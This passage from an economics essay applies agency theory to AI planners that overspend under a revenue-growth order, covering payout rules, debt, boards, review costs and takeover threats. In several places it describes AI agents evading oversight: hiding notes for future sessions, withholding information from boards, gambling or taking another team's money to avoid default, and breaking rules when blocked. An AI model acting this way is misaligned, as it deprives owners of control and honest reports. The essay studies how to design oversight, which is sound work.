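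The 11 companies had little reason to invest the money. Investors valued the median firm at 52 cents for every dollar of assets on its books, or 35 cents if the first figure already included the award. Managers who served shareholders would have returned most of the money to them, perhaps after paying for some overdue closures. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that the firms' behaviour best fits managers who try to keep the company alive and independent with themselves in charge.

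Eleven firms, many of them in financial trouble, are a small sample to generalize from. The sample also cannot show what an agent without a career would do. The managers' inferred motive is to keep their jobs, whereas the retail planner would keep a windfall because it could buy revenue with it. Researchers could easily run a similar experiment on planners by adding $4m to a simulated unit's account, without adding any good projects, and recording how much the planner returned.

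The evidence on budgets comes from a much larger dataset, and it suggests that owners who collect whatever is left over may encourage wasteful spending. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied purchasing by US federal agencies, which mostly lose any money they have not spent by the end of the year. Their explanation is that agencies first hold money back in case something urgent comes up, then rush to spend it on whatever is available if nothing does.

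Liebman and Mahoney examined nearly all federal contracts and found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average earlier week. An early draft of the study, covering 2004 to 2009, reported the jump in all major agencies. High spending at the end of the year need not be wasteful, so they also compared quality ratings for $130 billion of information technology projects. Year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to be rated below the middle of the scale.

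One agency that could carry unspent technology money into the next year had neither the year-end rush nor the drop in quality. This comparison supports the proposed explanation, although a single agency may differ from the others in many ways. Liebman and Mahoney estimated from a model that letting all agencies carry money over would improve welfare by up to 13%. According to Chicago Booth, they said this would work only if Congress did not take the saved money or cut later budgets because of it. They also cautioned that Congress would have less control and that officials might put off decisions.

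Letting the planner carry unspent money into the next year would not help the retail owner. Carryover works for an agency that wants to spend well and only fears losing the money. A planner told to grow would spend the extra $4m on next year's weak projects. The owner still needs to take the unspent money, but without setting a deadline that the planner can avoid by spending it first.

### Taking the money from a planner

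The simplest way is to take the cash as it comes in. The owner can instruct the bank to move part of the unit's cash to another account every day, before the planner can commit it. An order to return whatever is left in December would bring in nothing, because the planner would have spent it by then.

The owner also has to decide how much cash to move. The table compares three rules for when the unit's cash varies but its good projects always need $6m. The owner loses $0.5m for each $1m the good projects are short, and $0.6m for each $1m left for weak ones.

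| Rule | Loss if cash is $8m | Loss if cash is $10m | Loss if cash is $12m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take $4m | $1.00m | $0 | $1.20m |
| Take 40% of the cash | $0.60m | $0 | $0.72m |
| Take everything above $6m | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The fixed payment, the payout rule most like debt, does worst. *Managerial discretion and optimal financing policies with cash flow uncertainty*, which builds on Stulz's 1990 work, finds that debt has the same weakness in companies. If shareholders don't know how much cash to expect, debt is a poor way to control how much managers can misuse. The paper predicts that firms will borrow less as earnings become harder to forecast.

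Companies use fixed payments anyway because outsiders cannot easily verify a manager's claim about how much cash was available, while a court can verify whether $4m arrived. The retail owner can check the unit's bank account, so the payment does not need to be fixed. The dividend promises Jensen discussed were weak because the managers who made them could also break them. If the owner has arranged the daily transfer with the bank, the planner has no control over it, so on this point the payout rule works better on the planner than on a company's managers.

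This advantage disappears if the planner runs the whole company, including its treasury. Shareholders would then rely on the planner to declare the dividend, as they now rely on directors and managers, and would again have a reason to prefer debt, which an outside creditor can enforce.

Computing time needs a slightly different rule, because nobody can save unused server time for next year. A planner with a monthly quota loses nothing by filling the last days of the month with low-value work. The owner can instead release the quota in small amounts and let other teams use whatever the planner has not claimed. Helper agents and software accounts can have expiry dates, so that they stop working unless a person renews them, which makes shrinking the default.

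### What a rule about cash misses

Jensen cited a 1984 study of twelve large companies in which Gordon Donaldson found that managers tried to maximise what he called corporate wealth, which included "cash, credit, and other corporate purchasing power". An AI planner has access to the same substitutes for cash and a few others.

Supplier credit is the easiest form of borrowing to overlook. If the retail unit buys $24m of stock a year and starts paying after 60 days instead of on delivery, it has about $4m more in hand. The gain occurs only once, but it offsets a full year of the owner's transfers. To prevent this, the owner would have to tell suppliers that the planner cannot buy on credit, or count unpaid bills against the limit.

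A larger gap is that the planner can commit to spending money in later years. Suppose it leases a warehouse for ten years at $1m a year. The first payment uses only $1m of this year's limit, but at a 10% cost of capital the whole lease has a present value of $6.1m. Several such leases would absorb the unit's cash for years and leave no surplus for the owner to collect. A spending limit therefore has to count the full value of a contract on the day the planner signs it, or the owner can forbid contracts that last longer than the planner's own permission to operate.

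A planner can also avoid a payout by spending the money in advance. If it expects to lose $4m on Friday, it can buy $4m of server credits on Thursday. The bank account then has no surplus, but the planner can still use just as much computing power. The owner could have the bank deduct the payout before the planner can spend the money, and require the credits to be refundable.

Unlike cash, data and copies of software can be returned without being given up. A planner can hand over a customer list and keep a copy, or save the settings of a helper agent and start it again later. The accounts don't show how useful either one is. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included a job of this kind in their experiment, asking a model to resolve support tickets and pass on information through an approved queue. The forbidden shortcut was to leave hidden notes for its own future sessions. A spending limit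 would not have detected these notes, because writing them costs nothing.

The owner can control how these things are used. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from action control, which governs the tools it can use and the actions it can take when it acts. A saved helper can do little harm if it has no valid password when it restarts, and a customer list is of little use to a planner that cannot send messages or pay for advertising.

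### Gambling to make a payment

Debt can also make an agent's choices worse. Jensen and Meckling included the costs that debt creates in their agency costs, and one well-known example is reckless risk-taking by a firm about to default.

Suppose the retail unit has $3m in hand and owes $4m next week. It can put the $3m into a project that has a 20% chance of returning $10m and otherwise returns nothing. The project returns $2m on average, so its expected loss is $1m, but it is the unit's only way to avoid default.

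If the unit is a separate company with an outside lender and limited liability, the gamble is attractive to its owner.

| Average outcome | Hand over the $3m | Take the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lender | $3.0m | $0.8m |
| Owner | $0 | $1.2m |
| Total | $3.0m | $2.0m |

The lender would bear most of the loss, while the owner would keep the $6m left after a win. Some of the buyouts Jensen described avoided this conflict through strip financing, in which each investor holds the same proportion of the firm's shares and its riskier debt. An investor who held both would lose from the gamble.

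The retail owner is in much the same position if the $4m is an internal payment, because the owner is also the creditor and bears the whole $1m loss. But the planner decides whether to gamble, and its choice depends on how heavily it weighs default. If it counts the owner's money at face value and treats default as an extra loss of *D*, gambling costs it $1m and saves 0.2*D* on average, so it will gamble if *D* is above $5m.

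A planner under a growth mandate could easily exceed this figure without fear of dismissal. If default means a person takes control and ends the expansion, the planner loses all the revenue it expected to add later. It may not count the owner's $1m loss, since its order covers only revenue. A missed payment also puts it in a position like that of the models in *Instrumental Choices*, which broke rules most often when the official route was blocked. It might take the missing $1m from another team's account.

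The owner can reduce the danger by handing control to a person earlier, as soon as the unit's cash and expected receipts fall below the next payment. The person then takes over while the $3m is still there. Some of these handovers will prove unnecessary, for example because a customer pays sooner than expected. The owner can also leave more than the minimum in the account, or let the planner report a shortfall without counting the report as a failure.

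### Default without a job to lose

Jensen expected the threat of default to make organisations more efficient and to help managers overcome resistance to cutting back. A planner has no job to lose. If it also gives no weight to what happens after a default, it will not gamble to avoid one, but it also will not save for its debt payments.

Suppose the retail unit's owner leaves all $10m with the planner and requires a $4m payment at the end of the year. A planner that wants to avoid default will set aside $4m and leave the weak projects unfunded. A planner that doesn't care about default will spend everything and miss the payment. Control then passes to a person, but the owner has already lost $2.4m. If the owner required $1m every quarter instead, this second planner would miss the first payment after wasting about $0.6m.

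Debt still limits the loss from an indifferent planner, but it does so late, and more frequent payments help. A daily transfer by the bank works better than debt because it prevents the loss altogether. This reverses Jensen's ranking for human managers, at least where the owner controls the account.

Hart and Moore's use of debt applies better to AI planners. They criticised earlier theories for treating debt as a threat to dismiss a manager who fails to pay, since a firm could put that threat in the manager's contract without borrowing. In their model, debt limits how much new money the manager can raise, so it would still restrain an agent that was indifferent to default. The owner needs lenders who recognise the senior claim and do not waive it under pressure. Hart and Moore assume that renegotiating with creditors is prohibitively expensive, but a single friendly bank might be easy to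 persuade to waive its claim.

New borrowing can also defeat the purpose of the fixed payment. In Lambrecht and Myers (2014), *The Dynamics of Investment, Payout and Debt*, the managers of a mature company keep payouts steady and let debt absorb changes in its income. If a planner could likewise borrow $4m a year to pay the owner, it could still fund the weak projects. The owner would receive every payment on time, but the unit's debts would grow by $4m a year.

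Hart and Moore also point out that if managers were not self-interested, hard claims would be unnecessary and firms could use soft debt, which managers may postpone when they see fit. But a planner told to grow would postpone payment whenever it could find another project, just as an empire-building manager would, even if it had no interests of its own. The owner should therefore choose between hard and soft claims based on what the agent does with spare money, not on whether it has selfish motives.

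Transferring control to a person on default is still useful even when the planner is indifferent to it. In an internal arrangement, the owner can already take control at any time, so default adds no new power. But it sets a date and a simple test, which matter when the unit's reported results give nobody a reason to look more closely.

The transfer could happen in stages, as it does under strip financing. When a firm financed in this way misses payments on one security after another, its investors gain new rights each time, such as seats on the board. An owner could respond to a planner's first missed payment by blocking new contracts, to the second by reviewing each purchase before approving it, and to the third by switching the planner off. Each step requires a person who knows which suppliers, servers and helper agents the planner has been using and has the passwords to stop them. If only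 the planner has this information, the owner can take over the bank account without gaining control of the business.

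## Boards, approval and the cost of watching an AI planner

A board of directors, unlike a limit on cash, has to judge the planner's projects. If its members can tell good projects from weak ones, the owner can fund the $6m and refuse the $4m, which a cash limit alone cannot guarantee. But judging projects costs money, and the claim that AI planners are cheap to watch is largely a claim that judging their projects is cheap.

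### Who proposes and who approves

Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: proposing a use of resources (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring the results and setting rewards (monitoring). They argue that firms with absent owners survive partly because the people who initiate and implement decisions do not ratify or monitor them. Accountants apply the same rule when they advise that a clerk who bills customers should not also record their payments. At the top of the organisation, the board ratifies and monitors decisions, and it can also hire, dismiss and pay the senior managers.

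Fama and Jensen do not think every organisation needs to separate proposing from approving. Where one or two people have all the knowledge needed for decisions, it is more efficient to let them do both and to control the agency problem by making them the owners, as in a family firm. The retail planner has most of the detailed knowledge about its unit, but owning shares would not change its choices unless it was ordered to care about them. A small nonprofit is a closer match, since its managers have no claim on any surplus. Fama and Jensen expect even a small nonprofit to have a board, although it would run more efficiently without one if there were no agency problems.

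Suppose the planner proposes leasing a warehouse for ten years. It finds and prices the lease, a reviewer approves it, the planner signs, and the reviewer later compares the sales with the forecast. The approval has to come before the signing, because a reviewer who first sees a bad lease after it is signed can only prevent later mistakes. The owner can enforce this order by withholding the power to sign or pay until the reviewer has approved the lease.

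A board also needs information that does not come from the person it is checking. Colleagues learn a lot about each other just by working together, and Fama and Jensen think boards use this knowledge by asking lower managers about the senior ones. The lower managers cooperate because they want fair evaluations and promotion. A planner's helper agents have no promotion to seek, and the planner writes their instructions. The owner would need a technical substitute, such as sending each helper's records straight to the reviewer instead of through the planner.

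Outside directors also need a reason to do the job well. Fama and Jensen suggest that these directors want a reputation as experts in controlling decisions, which is worth more to them than their fees because most of them hold senior positions elsewhere. This incentive acts on the directors rather than the manager, so it still applies if people sit on the planner's board, but not if the reviewer is an AI with no career.

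### Why a strict board may learn less

Directors also advise the managers they monitor, and the two jobs can conflict. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, consider a chief executive who likes advice but dislikes interference. The board does both jobs better when it knows more, and it relies on him for much of its information.

In their model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the firm's possible projects. Sometimes the board learns it too. If it doesn't, he decides whether to share it. The board then does its own research and decides how hard to monitor. The harder it monitors, the more likely it is to take over the choice of project. If it does not take over, the chief executive chooses after hearing its advice.

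Independent directors monitor the chief executive more, because their careers do not depend on him. But if the board is too independent, he withholds information from it. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board that monitors him less but learns more from him. Adams and Ferreira assume the board cannot simply punish him for withholding information, since part-time directors may not know what they are missing.

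The chief executive in the model values control partly for its own sake and partly because losing it would weaken his authority and his standing in the job market. An AI planner may care about none of this, but if it is told to grow revenue, it may still do better by leaving the board uninformed. Suppose the weak projects would bring in $5m of sales, and an informed board's advice on the other projects would add $1m. A strict board stops the weak projects 20% of the time if it knows little about them and 80% of the time if it knows what they return. Informing it lowers expected sales from the weak projects by $3m (60% of $5m), so the planner loses $2m overall. A lenient board stops them 10% of the time if uninformed and 25% of the time if informed. Informing that board lowers expected sales from the weak projects by only $0.75m, so the planner gains $0.25m overall.

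| Board | Does it learn what the weak projects return? | Chance that it stops them | Average saving, out of $2.4m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, relying on the planner's reports | No | 20% | $0.48m |
| Lenient, relying on the planner's reports | Yes | 25% | $0.60m |
| Strict, with its own access to the figures | Yes | 80% | $1.92m |

The figures are invented, but they show how a lenient board can serve the owner better than a strict one, and how much the owner gains if the strict board doesn't need the planner's cooperation. Much of what a chief executive knows is in his head, but software can copy an AI planner's purchases, forecasts and messages into records that only the owner controls. If those records contain what the board needs, the case for a lenient board is weaker for AI planners than for human executives.

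Adams and Ferreira also find that separating the two jobs removes the chief executive's dilemma. Companies in several European countries have a management board and a separate supervisory board. The owner of a planner could likewise give it an adviser with no power over its budget and have someone else approve its plans. The approver would still need an independent source of information, because the planner would have no more reason than before to share what it knows.

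*Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009) models a chief executive whose shares in the firm and private benefits have opposite effects on his willingness to share information. The retail planner has neither, so what it is told to do matters more. A planner told to create value for the owner would have no reason to hide a project that returns 4%.

Baldenius and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, add that chief executives may entrench themselves by choosing complex projects that they understand much better than the board does. A planner could unintentionally make its business as hard to follow by running hundreds of small campaigns through dozens of helpers. The owner can refuse any plan the reviewer cannot follow, whether or not the complexity was intended.

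### Expansion that owners cannot see

Hope and Thomas (2008), in *Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure*, studied what happened when shareholders lost information about part of a business. A US accounting standard, SFAS 131, freed most American multinationals from having to report their earnings by region. Some companies kept reporting them and others stopped, and Hope and Thomas compared the two groups before and after the change.

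The companies that stopped had more growth in foreign sales, lower margins on those sales and a lower market value than those that continued. The two groups had not differed in this way before the change, and there was no similar gap in their domestic businesses.

The domestic comparison is useful because a badly run company would probably have done badly at home too. But the companies chose whether to stop reporting, and managers who already planned a wasteful expansion abroad had the most reason to stop. The study is therefore better evidence that unreported expansion tends to be wasteful than that the missing figures caused the waste.

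The single return in the retail unit's accounts hides its weak projects in a similar way. To find them, the owner needs to see the return on each project but doesn't need a record of the planner's individual actions. The returns on new projects would still be forecasts.

Disclosure can restrain managers because they expect awkward questions, or because shareholders see the figures and intervene. Only the intervention may restrain a planner. Monitoring did not visibly deter the models in *Instrumental Choices*, so the owner should not expect a planner to spend better just because someone can see the figures.

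### The cost of judging what the records show

Kolt points out that developers can make an agent record everything it does, but someone must still judge whether its actions served the owner. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of making these judgments will limit how much useful work AI agents can do. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of having a machine do a task, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. They point out that early AI products spread where people could check the output in seconds, as with images or short pieces of code. Retail projects that pay off over many years are much harder to check.

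The argument is theoretical, and better tools could save a lot of human time. Suppose the planner and its helpers take 20,000 actions a day, of which two harm the owner. A program screens them all and flags 200 for a person to review. It catches 80% of the harmful actions, or 1.6 a day on average, so more than 99% of the flagged actions are harmless. At five minutes each, the reviews take nearly 17 hours a day, which is enough work for two full-time reviewers.

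The program wrongly flags only about 1% of the harmless actions, but there are so many of these that the false alarms far outnumber the real cases. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, the owner pays $1,000 a day, or $625 for each harmful action found. Review is worth the money if the average harmful action does more than $625 of damage and the reviewers recognise harmful actions when they see them.

Catching more of the harmful actions soon becomes expensive. Suppose a more sensitive setting flags 600 actions and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The owner then pays for another 33 hours of review every day to find one more harmful action every five days.

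A human manager might make 20 decisions a day. At five minutes each, a reviewer could read all of them in 100 minutes. Each of the planner's actions takes only three seconds of human time to review, a hundredth as long, because the program does most of the reading. But the planner takes a thousand times as many actions, so reviewing them all takes ten times as long. If the planner does the work of ten managers, reviewing it takes the same amount of human time as reviewing all ten.

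Data on programming agents show how people handle this burden. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, or, in Fama and Jensen's terms, from ratification towards monitoring.

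Watching an agent and stepping in when needed suits programming, where users can usually undo a change to code, but it poorly suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as signing a ten-year lease. Anthropic judged 0.8% of the actions by other companies' agents to be irreversible. At that rate, a planner that takes 20,000 actions a day would send 160 of them for approval. Most would probably be trivial, since the category includes sending an email to a customer. The retail unit's true share could be quite different, because the 0.8% figure relies on Claude's classifications and nearly half of the actions in the sample were software work.

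An agent can also save its reviewers time by asking when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This would help the retail owner less, because a planner told to grow revenue has no reason to ask about the weak projects.

Reviewing actions one at a time also misses over-expansion. Buying an advertisement or reordering stock looks harmless on its own, and the waste becomes visible only when someone compares a project's total cost with what it earns. Anthropic had this problem when it studied other companies' agents, because it could review only individual actions and could not see how they combined.

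Reviewing projects is more promising. Suppose the unit splits its $10m into 100 projects of $100,000 each, 60 good and 40 weak. Suppose also that a careful review costs $5,000 per project, stops 80% of the weak ones and wrongly refuses 10% of the good ones.

| Effect of reviewing all 100 projects | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- |
| 32 weak projects stopped, saving $60,000 each | +$1.92m |
| 6 good projects refused, losing $50,000 each | −$0.30m |
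| Cost of the reviews | −$0.50m |
| Net gain to the owner | +$1.12m |

This assumes that the reviewer can usually tell a 4% project from a 15% one in advance, even though the planner supplies the forecasts. A reviewer might also read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) that this model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. The unit's accounts are a better check because they show how the planner's earlier forecasts turned out.

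### An AI supervisor on the same model

To spare people the work of approving plans, the owner might have another AI agent do it. Anthropic tried something like this in its office shop. In the first phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, choose the stock and set the prices. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

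Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius had to report to another agent, Seymour Cash, whose title was chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. In one message, Cash said that all financial decisions required its approval, set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and ended with "Build the empire."

| After the supervisor's arrival | Change or number |
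| --- | --- |
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests for lenient treatment refused | Over 100 |
| Requests for lenient treatment approved | About eight times as many |

Cash, the AI chief executive, refused only about one request in nine. The fall in discounts also makes it look stricter than it was, because some of its generosity took the form of refunds and store credits, which gave up the whole price rather than part of it. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

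The shop did start to make money. Loss-making weeks became rare, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes steady weekly profits from October 2025. Anthropic gives much of the credit to fixed procedures. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer, but more realistic. Other changes helped too, including a stock list that showed what each item had cost and clearer instructions about discounts. Anthropic also added a separate agent to handle custom clothing and other merchandise. That agent did well, partly because its job was clearly distinct from Claudius's.

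Anthropic attributes Cash's poor record to the fact that it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Unlike a required price check, which gave Claudius a fact it didn't have, Cash mostly gave it another opinion from the same model.

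A second opinion helps much less when both reviewers make the same errors. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts 20% of the bad deals it considers. If a supervisor has the same error rate but its errors are unrelated to the agent's, only 4% of bad deals will get through. If it makes exactly the same errors, 20% will still get through. Catalini and colleagues, like Kolt, warn that an AI checking another AI may share its errors.

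Company directors count as independent if no job, family tie or large financial interest binds them to the managers. An AI supervisor has none of these ties but can still be a poor check on an AI planner. Using a different model as the supervisor should reduce the errors it shares with the planner, although models trained on similar text may still have some in common. A different model would not help much if it knew only what the planner reported, and it would not help if it had the same goal as the planner. Cash had a revenue target, and a supervisor with a revenue target has no reason to refuse $4m of projects that raise revenue.

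The supervisor's authority was not secure either. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. In the growing confusion, Claudius announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to reinstate Cash. An owner should make approval depend on something outside the planner, such as a bank that will not release a payment without a director's signature.

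All this comes from one uncontrolled trial. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 while also changing the tools and instructions, and employees grew tired of asking for deals. Nobody ran the improved shop without Cash to see whether it would have done better. Later instructions corrected some of Cash's faults, so a better-prompted supervisor might have looked more useful. A person still had to approve Claudius's purchases, so the trial did not test an AI supervisor as the last check on spending. Anthropic also suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, and a planner that overspends because it was told to grow might need a different kind of supervisor.

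### What to send to human directors

Human directors have little time, so the owner has to choose what they see. In the 100-project example, a review gains the owner about 16 cents per dollar of proposed spending, before the cost of the review. If each review costs $5,000, projects above about $31,000 are worth sending to the board. Fixed procedures can handle smaller ones, such as a program that compares each forecast return with the 10% cost of capital. The threshold should apply to whole plans, so ten $10,000 campaigns for the same new product line count as one $100,000 decision.

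Some decisions should go to the board whatever their size, including borrowing and any contract that outlasts the planner's permission to operate. The planner should also not be able to approve changes to its own order or spending limit, or give new helpers authority to spend. The onion contract is a reason to add to this list any type of agreement the unit has not signed before, since both the planner and an AI reviewer may miss a rule that a lawyer would know. For routine purchases, the audited spending limit in Harris and Raviv's theory takes less of the directors' time than approving each one.

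The planner can produce proposals much faster than directors can read them. If silence counts as approval, weak projects will get through in a busy month without anyone deciding on them. If silence counts as refusal, the owner will lose some good projects to delay. In this example, each good project lost costs $50,000 and each weak one approved costs $60,000, so neither rule is clearly better. For a ten-year lease, refusal is the safer default because the owner can still approve the lease next month but cannot easily cancel it once it is signed.

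An experiment could test whether AI planners are cheaper to watch than human managers. Researchers would give both groups the same simulated retail business, in which a known number of the available projects are weak. Human reviewers, who would not be told that number, would try to stop the weak projects. For each group, the researchers would add up the cost of the reviewers' time, the good projects wrongly refused or delayed, and the weak projects that got through. Planners are cheaper to watch if this total is lower per dollar invested, even if each planner takes thousands of times as many actions as a manager.

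The researchers could also give some reviewers the full record of the planner's actions and others only a monthly account of each project. If the full record did not prevent enough extra waste to cover the cost of reading it, logging everything the planner does would be no advantage against over-expansion. The researchers could then have the planner take ten times as many actions on the same budget. The cost of review should rise steeply if Catalini and colleagues are right about human time, but it should hardly change if reviewers can work from project accounts.

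## Takeover threats, dismissal and reputation

A reviewer can stop a weak project, but the manager who proposed it can then propose another. Owners can also replace that manager, and managers who fear dismissal may be more careful. In a company with many small shareholders, who rarely act together, pressure to replace a manager often has to come from outside.

### The market for corporate control

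In 1965, the legal scholar Henry Manne described how the threat of a takeover puts outside pressure on managers. If a company's managers do worse than others would, its shares sell for less than they could. As Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* explains, the low price attracts rival managers, who offer shareholders a premium over the market price, take control, and profit if better management makes the shares worth more. The bidder gains by finding waste, so shareholders don't have to look for it themselves. The process works only if the share price closely follows the quality of management.

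Suppose the retail unit were a listed company whose human manager overspends as the planner does. Each year's $10m of cash would produce $10.6m of value instead of $13m. If this continued forever and investors saw the waste, the company would be worth $106m instead of $130m at a 10% discount rate. A bidder who pays 20% over the market price spends an extra $21.2m to gain $24m by ending the waste, which leaves $2.8m for fees. At a 30% premium, the bidder loses $7.8m. A manager can therefore waste a lot before a takeover becomes profitable.

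### Managers shielded from takeover

If the threat of takeover restrains managers, those with more protection from it should make worse spending decisions. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2007), in *Corporate Governance and Acquirer Returns*, found this pattern in managers' choice of acquisitions. The 2005 draft covers 3,333 acquisitions by US companies between 1990 and 2003. It counts how many of 24 antitakeover provisions each buyer had, such as a staggered board, which lets shareholders replace only some of the directors each year.

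Masulis and colleagues found that buyers' shares rose by an average of 0.2% in the five days around the announcement, after adjusting for the market as a whole. Each extra antitakeover provision lowered this return by about 0.1 percentage points, and the best-protected firms had about ten more provisions than the least protected. A staggered board was associated with a return about 0.5 percentage points lower, or nearly $30m for the average buyer.

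Bad managers might adopt defences and also make bad purchases, without the defences causing the bad purchases. To check this, Masulis and colleagues controlled for each company's earlier operating performance, and looked separately at firms that had gone public before 1990 and so had mostly adopted their defences well before the purchases. The pattern survived both checks. But *Do Poorly Governed Acquirers Transfer Wealth to Targets in Cross-Border Acquisitions?* reports that when US companies bought foreign ones, buyers with more defences had higher announcement returns, even though they seemed to overpay. Carline and Gogineni (2021), in *Antitakeover provisions and investment in mergers and acquisitions*, call the effect of takeover defences on shareholders ambiguous.

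*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) studies takeover protection that companies had not chosen for themselves. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty US states passed business combination laws, which made a hostile bidder wait three to five years before merging with its target or selling the target's assets, unless the board had agreed beforehand. The laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Two plants in New York could therefore share a local economy while only one had a protected owner.

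| Outcome | Change after the law |
| --- | --- |
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4% |
| Head-office staff | Up roughly 10% |
| Plants closed each year | Down about 2 points, from about 9% |
| Plants opened each year | Down about 2 points, from nearly 7% |
| Firm size and capital spending | No significant change |
| Return on capital | Down by nearly 1% |

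Managers freed from the threat of takeover opened fewer plants, closed fewer and paid people more, which Bertrand and Mullainathan read as a wish for a quiet life. Empire-builders should have opened more plants. The only active empire-building they found was growth in head-office staff. They add that career worries could produce some of the same results, since a manager might avoid projects that would reveal his ability.

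Unlike the managers, the retail planner would keep opening new product lines without a takeover threat, because it has been told to grow and finds the work no strain. It would share only their reluctance to close things, since closing a loss-making line reduces revenue. If takeovers help mainly by pushing inactive managers to act, they would do little to improve a planner that is already expanding.

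The evidence from takeover laws is also less reliable than it looks. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that the effect of such a law depends on a company's other legal protections. They note in a 2015 draft that 38 states had an earlier set of strong antitakeover laws until a Supreme Court decision in 1982. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data begin in 1976, so their study treats many very well protected companies as unprotected. Some companies also had their own defences, and others had lobbied for the law.

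Karpoff and Wittry reran eight studies of seven outcomes, including capital spending and asset growth. Once they accounted for the legal context, business combination laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of the seven. They did not test wages or plant openings, so their work does not overturn the quiet-life results, though those results are open to the same doubt. Karpoff and Wittry still think researchers can learn from these laws if they use better controls.

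Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, is more sceptical. Using newer statistical methods, he finds little evidence that the laws consistently changed what companies did. Lawyers attribute this to the poison pill, a defence that dilutes a hostile bidder's stake by giving new rights to the other shareholders. Once courts had approved the pill, Baker explains, a state law added little protection. If the laws hardly changed the threat of takeover, we cannot learn much from them about how managers behave without that threat.

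*Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a legal review of research on mergers, concludes that the market for corporate control produces no meaningful benefits. That seems too strong given the results on acquisitions, but takeover threats have only a limited effect on managers, so even a small effect on AI planners would match it.

Planners have no shares, so a takeover threat can only apply to the company that uses one. A bidder who bought the company could quickly replace "grow revenue" with a better order, and fear of such a bid might lead the company's managers to change the order first. The threat works on the people who instruct the planner, so it doesn't need to affect the planner itself. It is weak if the unit is a small part of a large company. If the parent company is worth $10bn, the $24m of lost value is about a quarter of 1% of its value, which no bidder would notice.

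The owner could create a closer equivalent to a takeover threat by opening the unit's accounts to rival suppliers of planners and offering the winner a share of any saving. Outsiders would then gain by finding waste, as they do in a takeover. The owner would not have to pay a $21.2m premium to switch planners, so it would be worth correcting much smaller amounts of waste.

### Why managers care about their record

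Even without a takeover, career concerns may lead a manager to behave well. *Motivation Under Monopsony* (2026) summarises the standard models, which Eugene Fama and Bengt Holmström developed in the early 1980s. Employers cannot see a worker's ability directly, so they infer it from her results. Rival employers bid up her wage after good results, while after bad ones her current employer can credibly threaten to dismiss her and so bargain the wage down.

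A simple version shows what this requires. Let a manager's output be the sum of ability, effort and luck. Ability varies among managers with variance *v*, and luck varies with variance *n*. When output is a dollar higher than expected, employers cannot tell how much of it was luck, so they raise their estimate of her ability by only

s = v / (v + n).

If next year's wage equals expected output, that wage rises by the same amount. A manager who values a dollar next year at δ dollars today therefore gains δs from each extra dollar she produces now. If ability and luck vary equally, s is one half, so with δ at 0.9 she gains 45 cents. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they estimate her ability, so she does not fool them, but if she stopped making the effort she would look less able than she is.

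The motive disappears if any part is missing. A manager about to retire has no later wage to protect. *s* is close to zero if results depend almost entirely on luck, if other employers never see them, or if everyone already knows the manager's ability. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the 1999 version of Holmström's model and found that the results did not change qualitatively.

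Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) shows that career concerns can harm owners, because a manager cares about the market value of her skills while owners care about the firm's financial return, and the two may be only weakly related. If employers admire people who have run large businesses, a manager who worries about her career will want to run a larger one, and the $4m of weak projects would improve her prospects.

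### The record of a model version

The retail planner earns no wage, and nobody will offer it a better job. The closest thing it has to a reputation is that of the model version it runs on. Thousands of companies may use that version, and researchers publish results about it by name. In the *Instrumental Choices* experiment, for example, two named Gemini models accounted for most of the forbidden shortcuts. A company choosing a planner can look up such results more easily than it can learn why a job applicant left her last employer.

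If customers leave a version of the planner that wastes money, the developer is the one that loses income, so it has a reason to fix the next version. This is an ordinary incentive because it works on people who care about income, and it doesn't require the planner to want anything.

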